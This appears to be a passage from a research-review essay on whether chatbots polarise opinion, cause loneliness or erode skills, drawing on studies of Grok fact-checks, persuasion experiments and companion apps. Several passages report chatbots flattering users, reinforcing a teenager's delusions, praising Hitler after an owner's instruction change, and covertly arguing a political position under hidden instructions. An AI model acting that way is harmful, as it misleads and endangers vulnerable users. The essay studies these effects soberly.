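new view = old view + 0.1 × (chatbot's position − old view)

Extreme users would become more moderate, but people in the middle would drift slightly apart. A hardline conservative at 9 who uses Grok would move to 8.7, and a hardline leftist at 1 who uses GPT would move to 1.3, narrowing the gap between them from 8 points to 7.4. Two people who start at 5 and choose different chatbots would end up at 5.1 and 4.9.

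Critics quickly attacked the analysis. UnHerd (2026) called it "at best, questionable", and the blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) complained that Burn-Murdoch never explained what it means for social media to be populist. The second complaint weakens his contrast with social media, but not his findings about chatbots. A more serious limitation is that his users were simulated. Although the analysis is good evidence of what chatbots say, it is weak evidence of what people end up believing, because real people change the subject, lose interest or decide that the chatbot is biased.

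Burn-Murdoch also treats moderate and expert views as if they matched. If nearly all economists opposed a tariff that most voters liked, a chatbot couldn't agree with both. A chatbot can also be moderate without being neutral. Researchers quoted in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) found that all the most popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask how to vote.

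Matthews considers sycophancy the strongest objection to his view, since a chatbot that supports one user's delusions is no longer giving everyone the same picture. He guesses that this happens to a minority of people after very long conversations. Burn-Murdoch's personas are some evidence that knowing a user's politics isn't enough to make a chatbot agree with them. But a short description of someone's beliefs contains much less information than a year of remembered conversations, and people can always ask for the best case for their own side. To check whether memory is making answers more personal, researchers could ask the same political questions from accounts with long and very different histories, and repeat the test as companies improve the memory.

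Owners can also change what a model says to everyone. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Later that year xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and within days it praised Hitler, so the company withdrew many of the changes. The Argument concludes that Musk has had little success moving Grok to the right. This seems too strong, because the same article cites a New York Times analysis that found Grok had moved right on government and the economy, and Burn-Murdoch later placed it on the centre-right. Owners can apparently shift a model's politics somewhat if they do it less crudely.

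### Asking Grok whether a post is true

X is the best place to observe people using a chatbot to settle factual disputes, because anyone can tag Grok under a post and the answer is public. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok or Perplexity, a rival chatbot that also answered on X. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

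When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false, so two users who consulted different chatbots would have received opposite verdicts. People mostly ask about disputed posts, so chatbots probably agree more often on ordinary questions.

Renault and colleagues also compared Grok with professional fact-checkers. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that in a later version of the study, with 188 posts, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%. By that measure Grok was nearly as reliable as a second fact-checker, though the low agreement among the professionals shows how hard these posts were to judge.

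The partisan split in who asks could matter less if people believed the answers. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew the verdict came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A chatbot may be polite and patient, as Williams says, and still lose some influence because people associate it with its owner.

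Wack and Warren studied the mistake of doubting something true, which people who worry about misinformation often overlook. They collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok clearly judged true or false, it judged 51.4% to be true. X's other system for checking posts, Community Notes, relies on volunteers and doesn't display notes that confirm a post is accurate. A chatbot can correct people who doubt something true as well as people who believe something false. However, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most users had to trust the verdict or look for evidence themselves.

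Grok's effect on X as a whole is probably small. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025, and 17.8% of the requests were for verification. About 77% of the users asked Grok only once during the period, and usually few people besides the person asking saw the reply.

It is also less reliable during crises such as wars, when people need it most. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found that Grok was inconsistent and struggled to recognise AI-generated images and video. More than a year later, ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during another conflict in the region, Grok sometimes missed manipulated images and sometimes answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. Williams's argument gives no reason to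 expect good answers in the first hours of a war, because there is no expert consensus yet for a model to repeat.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Experts can be wrong even when they agree. Matthews admits that network television drew Americans towards a slanted consensus. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in Alabama. A few years later Smith could have said the same things without trouble.

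Williams also concedes the point. Hvylya reports that he compares chatbots to a proposal by Walter Lippmann, the American journalist who suggested about a century ago that expert "intelligence bureaus" should gather facts and explain them to citizens. Williams thinks chatbots are bringing this about by accident and share the proposal's main weakness, because expert opinion is often biased, and a society with fewer competing views is slower to notice.

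The similarity that makes chatbots likely to draw people together also makes their errors harder to catch, because it leaves fewer competing views to check them against. Suppose that five newspapers each have a 10% chance of getting an important story wrong, independently of one another. The chance that all five get it wrong is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If five chatbots learned from the same articles and always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 10%. Real chatbots fall somewhere in between, as the disagreements between Grok and Perplexity show.

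### How persuasive is one conversation?

Williams's best evidence that people will listen to chatbots comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued against it, and belief in the theory fell. Esther Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that such conversations reduce belief even when people think they are talking to a human, so the effect seems to come from the arguments rather than from special trust in machines. Across nine trials, belief in conspiracy theories fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move a typical believer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 33rd.

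Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They asked people in Britain how strongly they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a human or an AI model that argued for the policy. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further the persuaders moved people toward agreement than the neutral chats did.

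| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved by the humans | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, which measured behaviour instead of opinions, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

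AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This supports one part of Williams's argument, that a chatbot can apply a huge store of knowledge to a particular question. It gives less support to the idea that patience and politeness make the difference, because the restricted AI was presumably still patient and polite.

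AI can also persuade people to believe false claims, including conspiracy theories, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an earlier set of experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). These models had instructions to persuade, which a chatbot answering an ordinary question usually doesn't have. The results are therefore better evidence of what a company or campaign could do with AI than of what ChatGPT does by default.

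Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a campaign can show an advertisement to people who never asked for it, while the participants in all these experiments had agreed to a conversation about a topic that researchers had chosen.

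### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Joshua Kalla, who worked on the comparison with advertisements, also helped run an experiment without this captive audience, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks.

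One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and at the end one of those groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because conversations about jobs and money offer many chances to mention it.

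| | Hidden argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7. The hidden argument did shift opinion slightly on the broader measure.

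The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who met at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was roughly

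0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets seems to have a much weaker effect than an argument someone chose to have.

The comparison slightly favours the open conversation over the hidden argument, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that took a favourable view of it. Opinions rose by 0.168 standard deviations at first and were still 0.101 higher three weeks later, about 60% of the original effect. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be 0.22 standard deviations after three weeks, still more than six times the effect of eight weeks of hints.

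### Slow influence

Velez and colleagues found little sign that AI influences opinion slowly, through many small nudges that nobody notices, as people who reason from social media feeds often imagine. They surveyed people weekly and saw no growing effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings met more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. The effect also looked larger among people who had an opening for such a conversation within a day of the final survey, which may mean that the nudges fade instead of adding up. But this is weak evidence, because those people weren't a random group.

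The experiment doesn't rule out that thousands of nudges would add up, because people saw only two or three on average. But it does show how hard it is for a chatbot to deliver that many. A feed can show a political post to someone who opened the app to look at holiday photos, while a chatbot mostly answers what people ask. The chatbot in the experiment raised its subject only where this seemed natural, yet its users were more likely than others to say it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it.

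Anthropic's own figures show that Americans seldom discuss politics with a chatbot. In late September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections, about 5.75% of conversations with its chatbot Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, and only about 0.5% were about elections or voting. The first figure is close to the 6% of Facebook posts that concerned politics in 2020, but people see far more posts than they have conversations with chatbots. At these rates, a hypothetical person who saw 100 posts a day and had ten chatbot conversations a week would see 42 political posts a week and have about one political conversation every two weeks.

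If chatbots change political opinions, then, they will probably do it through occasional conversations that people start themselves, much as a knowledgeable friend might. A rough estimate of the effect on the whole population is

average change = share of people who have such a conversation × effect of one conversation

If 5% of voters discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side, and each conversation had the 21-point effect from the experiment, overall support would change by about 1 point, which could decide a close election. This estimate is probably too high, because people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be interested in it already and have firmer views.

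A company that wanted to influence an election would therefore do better to slant its AI's answers to political questions than to slip politics into conversations about recipes. Velez and colleagues didn't test this. Individual users would find the slant harder to notice because a political answer to a political question isn't out of place, but outsiders could still catch it by asking the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT team that did something similar before the 2024 US election, asking a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day from July to November.

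The shortage of political conversations also limits Williams's forecast, since experts gain only if people consult chatbots about politics. After Britain's general election in July 2024, 9% of adults said they had used chatbots for political information in the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). The chatbot figure has probably grown. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* cites reports from July 2026 of Americans photographing their ballots and asking chatbots for help. People also read AI answers without opening a chatbot, because Google puts AI summaries above its search results. In March 2025, users who saw a summary were half as likely to click on a link as those who didn't, according to a Pew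 study that The Argument cites.

How much this helps people depends on what the chatbot replaces. In the British study, people who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the internet. A chatbot may therefore leave someone no better informed than a search engine would, but it might help a good deal if it replaces a feed full of rumours.

So far, the evidence supports Matthews and Williams on what chatbots say, but it doesn't show that chatbots have changed public opinion much in either direction. None of these studies measured whether people came to dislike the other party less. Commercial incentives could also prevent the predicted convergence. American television news drew people together while three networks shared the audience, but Matthews notes that when there are dozens of channels, they benefit from standing out. Republicans already prefer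 Grok for checking posts, while Democrats prefer Perplexity. If AI companies can earn more by serving one party's voters, chatbots could divide people as cable news channels do, even if they never work like a social media feed.

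## Will chatbots make people lonelier?

*When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026) cites a study in which more than a quarter of American adults, and nearly 40% of those under 50, had turned to chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. Forecasters who reason from social media expect this use to make people lonelier. Loneliness is the feeling of having less connection with others than one wants, so a student can be lonely in a crowded dormitory. Researchers often measure it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which people rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply to them.

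### Envy or attachment?

Social media feeds may make people lonely by showing them parties they weren't invited to, and by taking up time they could have spent with someone. A private conversation with a chatbot should cause much less envy, but it takes time too. If feeds cause loneliness mainly by taking up time, chatbots could cause just as much.

A chatbot offers patient attention at any hour and usually agrees. People might therefore become attached to it and get less practice with other people, who interrupt and get bored. False beliefs might also grow, because nobody else is there to object. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told Laine Perfas that people need some friction from their friends, such as being told to get out of bed or to apologise.

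Chatbots could also plausibly make people less lonely. A chatbot that helps someone finish work early leaves more time for friends, and a shy person can use one to rehearse a difficult conversation.

### The MIT and OpenAI experiment

In the best-known experiment on these questions, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

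In the current version of the paper, none of these randomised differences had a significant effect. The first version emphasised that participants were less lonely on average at the end, especially after using the engaging voice. But *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) points out that everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so chatbots may not have caused the small average fall in loneliness.

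The alarming headlines came from a different finding, that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Fang and colleagues didn't assign how long each person used the chatbot, so this finding has the same weakness as studies that compare heavy and light users of social media. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the participants go through a break-up during the month. The break-ups make them 10 points lonelier and lead them to talk to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while everyone else talks to it for 3. The heavy users will be 10 points lonelier than the light users even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

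Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, also argue that loneliness may have led to heavier use, and liken the reaction to earlier alarms about screen time. One of their statistical objections is weaker. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting loneliness when predicting their final loneliness, and Ophir and colleagues think this would make a heavy user look harmed even if he had improved. They imagine a man whose score falls from the maximum of 32 to 22, which is still lonelier than most. But the adjustment compares him with others who started at 32. If they typically finish at 29, he counts as 7 points less lonely than expected, which would make the chatbot look helpful. The adjustment still can't account for events during the month, such as the break-ups.

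Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and nobody averaged as much as 28 minutes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of either harm or safety for people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

### Experiments with companion chatbots

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises early experiments in which chatbots designed for companionship relieved loneliness for up to a week, including one that compared them with watching YouTube. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) proposes that these chatbots work mainly by making people feel heard.

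Longer experiments have been less encouraging. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one. Guingrich and Graziano ran another with Replika, a popular companion app. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues compared warmer and colder versions of the same model. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid people to stop using AI.

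| Experiment | People | Length | What researchers compared | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 new students | 2 weeks | A supportive chatbot, a one-sentence daily journal, or texting a fellow student | Only texting a student reduced it |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 American adults | 3 weeks | Replika or word games, at least 10 minutes a day | No difference found |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | 4 weeks | Warmer or colder chatbots, 5–10 minutes each weekday | No difference found on an index of loneliness and social contact |
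| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | Giving up AI for 14 days or for 1 day | 0.10 standard deviations lower after 14 days |

In the student experiment, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a stranger and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot or kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did. It also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were less likely to show it empathy in return. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to support someone else. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't isolate that effect.

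Guingrich and Graziano's experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. With fewer than 80 people finishing in each group, a difference would have to be about 0.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant, three times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. Their follow-up is evidence against the fear that companion chatbots are unusually addictive. Four weeks after the study ended, 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing, while only 22% of the Replika group said they had kept chatting. But the people in the Replika group had not sought out a companion themselves.

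Kirk and colleagues found clearer signs of attachment. They adjusted a language model's warmth as it wrote by shifting the numbers it uses to represent text. The settings ranged from −1, which made replies formal, to +1, which made them chatty and personal. People became most attached at around 0.5, and the warmest setting put them off. The median model released in 2025 behaved as if set to about 0.28.

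In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Even so, people with warm models reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger desire for AI companionship in future. Neither their emotional health nor their social health improved.

Kirk and colleagues also counted the people who came to want the AI more over the month while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Since 23% of all participants showed it, roughly a fifth must have done so even with cold models, so warmth explains only a small part of the pattern. It would also be premature to call mild sadness at parting after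 a month of use an addiction.

### Two weeks without AI

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is most similar to the ones that paid people to leave Facebook. The researchers recruited Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants on participants' computers. As in the later Facebook experiment, the comparison group also quit briefly.

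About 84% of these people used AI most often for work and other productive tasks rather than as a companion, and a fifth had never used it socially. Yet those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely, saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Asking a colleague even a practical question, such as how to fix a spreadsheet, may lead to a more personal conversation.

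Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood, but with 625 people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.06 standard deviations Allcott and colleagues found for quitting Facebook. The evidence on how AI changed loneliness is also tentative. People who spent more time socialising after a week were less lonely at the end, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to socialise, so people who already felt less lonely may have gone out more.

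Quitting ChatGPT helped heavy daily users no more than it helped lighter users. If daily use caused loneliness in proportion to the minutes spent, as many readers concluded from the MIT and OpenAI experiment, heavy users should have benefited more. People who had had accounts longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had stopped asking other people for help.

Two weeks after the experiment, the group that had quit for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. This figure is less reliable because about 76% of that group answered the last survey, compared with 66% of the comparison group, and those who dropped out may have felt different from those who stayed. Also, among participants who shared their usage records, the two groups' ChatGPT use did not differ significantly by then.

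*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found that those who felt more supported by chatbots became more anxious in company later. In one of the two intervals between surveys, they also became less lonely. The study was observational, so students who were already becoming anxious may have preferred chatbots.

Chatbots can also encourage people to see each other. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which college students talked with an AI about either good social interactions or breathing exercises. Those who discussed social interactions reported more contact with people the next day. A chatbot designed to encourage people to see their friends may have the opposite effect from one designed as a companion.

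### Relief tonight and loneliness next year

A chatbot can relieve loneliness every time someone uses it and still make them lonelier over a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man who lives alone feels lonely most evenings. Talking to a chatbot lowers his loneliness by 5 points on a 100-point scale until he goes to bed. Phoning his brother does the same, but each call also strengthens their relationship and lowers his usual loneliness by 0.2 points. If the chatbot replaces two calls a week for a year, he ends up lonelier than he would have been by

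2 × 52 × 0.2 ≈ 21 points

A survey after each conversation would show only the relief. If he had nobody to phone, he would lose no human contact by using the chatbot. This is why the comparison group matters so much in these experiments. It may also be why Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student study, thinks chatbot companions could be valuable to isolated older people even though they didn't help students surrounded by potential friends.

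*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for about a year, without randomly assigning them to use chatbots. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunigan Folk, a co-author, told 404 Media that chatbots might be "social junk food", but he cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

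Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links, as in the earlier formula for mediators, gives

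−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations

This is a very small effect even if it is causal. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Also, nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out.

Surveys of this kind may also be wrong about who uses chatbots for company. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a related survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for use, but slightly over half described a chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner. Intense use was associated with low well-being mainly among people with few offline relationships. These people might suffer most if a chatbot replaced a friend, but they are also the most likely to want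 a chatbot because they were already unhappy.

### Reports of delusion and suicide

Experiments with a few thousand people can't detect a harm that affects one person in ten thousand, so most of the evidence that chatbots contribute to delusions or suicide comes from individual cases. In one case, ChatGPT encouraged a man named Allan Brooks to believe that the world's fate depended on him.

Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports the case of a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital in London. She hadn't slept for a week, was hearing voices and had delusions of grandeur. Her parents found that she had sent a chatbot thousands of messages over the previous three months. It had told her that a boy or girl she liked liked her back, and its replies to her questions about past lives suggested she had supernatural powers. She later said she would stay up talking to it for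 five hours at night and that it was "like a replacement friend".

She also had a family history of mood disorders, earlier symptoms of depression, and a probable viral infection, and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Doctors eventually diagnosed bipolar disorder. The chat log is good evidence that the chatbot reinforced her false beliefs, and it could also have made her worse by keeping her awake. But mania makes people sleep less and talk more, so some of the night-time conversations may have been early symptoms. Aquilina concludes only that chatbots may help bring on or prolong serious illness together with other risks.

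In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over evidence that a doctor doesn't have, including complete conversations and internal safety tests. This evidence may show what the company's staff knew and whether they ignored a warning, which can help decide who was responsible for a particular death. But lawsuits can't show how often such deaths happen, because families mostly sue after the worst outcomes and nobody sues when a chatbot persuades someone to call a helpline.

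To estimate how often chatbots cause harm, researchers need to know how many users would have come to harm anyway. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and, without them, 10 in every 100,000 would die by suicide each year, or 100,000 people in total. If chatbots prevented 5% of these deaths, 95,000 users would still die, and if they caused 5% more, 105,000 would. In either case, newspapers could find many people who had talked to a chatbot before their suicide.

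Hopkins and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that more than 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This shows how many people in danger a chatbot's replies might reach, but not how many were suicidal because of the chatbot or felt better afterwards. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, similarly treats dependency and the loss of human contact as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across the whole population.

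Social media is only a partial precedent for these cases. Both technologies can keep a troubled teenager awake, and parents have sued over both. But other users may see a harmful post and object to it, while a chatbot's replies are private. A closer precedent may be what psychiatrists call *folie à deux*, in which two people come to share a delusion. Hopkins and colleagues cite a commentary that uses this comparison to describe how a flattering chatbot and a vulnerable user could reinforce each other's errors. A chatbot conversation leaves a complete record, unlike a conversation between two people.

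### Which predictions hold so far?

The best-supported prediction is that people will become attached to chatbots, because Kirk and colleagues increased attachment by changing only the model's warmth. One two-week experiment supports the prediction that chatbots reduce contact with people. In that experiment, AI mostly replaced people's help with everyday tasks. The prediction that chatbots cause less envy than social media feeds is still almost untested, since none of these studies reported how people compared their lives with others'. The prediction about unchecked beliefs is plausible, but the experiments on sycophancy tested only single conversations, and the more serious evidence comes from individual cases.

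A year-long experiment with people who already use companion chatbots would settle much more. Researchers could randomly assign them to keep their usual chatbot, switch to one that is equally warm but encourages them to contact friends, or give up companions altogether. They would need to include isolated people as well as students, and to measure envy, time with others and loneliness throughout. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, in standard deviations, a simple comparison needs roughly

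people per group = 16 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 would require 1,600 people in each group, or 2,400 if a third dropped out. Paying the 2,400 people in one group $40 a week to stay off AI companions for a year would cost about $5 million, which a government or a large AI company could afford.

Even this experiment would be far too small to detect rare harms. If one person in 10,000 developed a serious delusion each year and chatbots doubled the risk, researchers would need about 235,000 people per group to have the same chance of detecting the increase. AI companies are among the few organisations that can run tests on that scale. OpenAI could give a less flattering model to a random half of its users and count how often signs of delusion or suicidal planning appeared in later conversations. Researchers would also need to follow people who stopped using ChatGPT, since some might have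 become too ill to continue and others might have recovered.

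## Which past technologies are the best guide to AI's effects on thinking and skill?

Social feeds affect thinking mostly by competing for attention, while a chatbot can do people's mental work for them. Research on feeds may help predict how often people will interrupt their work to check their phones. It is much less useful for predicting what happens to a skill when a machine takes over the work that used to train it.

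Calculators do arithmetic, computers store facts, satellite navigation picks routes and autopilots fly planes. People use all of these for cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool, so they are a better basis than social media for forecasting AI's effects on skill.

With any such tool, how well people do while using it can differ from what they can do without it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the change in unaided ability as

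ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is what someone can do without the tool before a period of using it, and K₁ is what they can do without it afterwards. The two can move in opposite directions because practice that feels harder often produces longer-lasting learning. A tool that removes the struggle may improve today's answers and leave the person worse at next month's exam.

### Calculators

Many parents and teachers feared that calculators would stop children learning arithmetic. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of school mathematics and found that average students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons got better at pencil-and-paper work in every grade except fourth. In that grade, when children are nine or ten, prolonged calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills.

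Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, combined 53 studies. In the version she published in 2003, students clearly gained when they could use calculators in both lessons and tests. When they could use them only in lessons, the results were mixed, but calculators did no harm. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an early review of 34 studies, similarly found benefits for computation, especially when the test allowed calculators, but little sign that students understood concepts better.

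The fact that nine-year-olds hadn't learned arithmetic yet probably doesn't explain the fourth-grade result, because younger children hadn't learned it either and Hembree and Dessart found no harm to them. A later meta-analysis found no significant difference in fourth-graders' overall achievement.

A 2008 experiment is better evidence that the order of learning matters. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz had third-graders practise multiplication either by working out the answers or by reading them off a calculator. Children who knew few of the answers beforehand learned more by working them out, but the method made no difference for children who already knew more.

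In most of the studies that Hembree and Dessart combined, teachers also kept teaching arithmetic and decided when students could use calculators, whereas a student with a chatbot at home decides alone when to use it.

### Search engines, satellite navigation and autopilots

In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner proposed the "Google effect", the idea that people remember less when they expect to be able to look things up. In one of their experiments, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more than those who believed it would save them. In another, people were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google" after being asked hard questions, which suggested that the questions had made them think of computers. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 prominent social science experiments in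 2018, and the one with hard questions was among the eight that did not replicate.

The experiment on saving has held up better, though Schooler and Storm found in 2021 that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to trust the computer to save it. Forgetting what a computer has stored can also be useful. Storm and Stone found in 2015 that people who saved one list of words before studying another remembered the second list better.

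Satellite navigation's effect on spatial memory seems to depend on whether the person or the device chooses the route. In a 2008 study by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues, people who walked through a town following a navigation device later drew less accurate maps of it than people who had been shown the way. In a 2020 study, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested the spatial memory of 50 drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used navigation more in between had declined more, though 13 people are too few for a firm conclusion. In 2021 Gregory Clemenson and colleagues tested a device that played a sound from the direction of the destination and left people to find their own way. Its users learned the layout better than people who got turn-by-turn instructions.

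Autopilots show what happens to people who mastered a skill long before a machine took it over. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where the plane was, working out the next step and noticing a failed instrument. Pilots who usually followed the flight in their heads while the autopilot flew seemed to keep these abilities better.

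Each tool therefore suggests a different prediction about chatbots.

| Source | What seemed to decide the outcome | Prediction for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Calculators | Whether the child already knew the skill | Beginners lose more than experts |
| Saved files | Whether people trusted the computer to keep them | People remember less of what they expect to be able to ask again |
| Satellite navigation | Who chose the route | People who get answers learn less than people who get hints |
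| Autopilots | Whether the pilot kept following the flight | Experts keep well-practised routines but get worse at decisions they no longer follow |

### Answers, hints and exam results

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the largest early experiment on AI and learning. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey did mathematics practice with one of two AI tools or, in the comparison group, with no AI. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor used the same model but gave hints that teachers had helped design.

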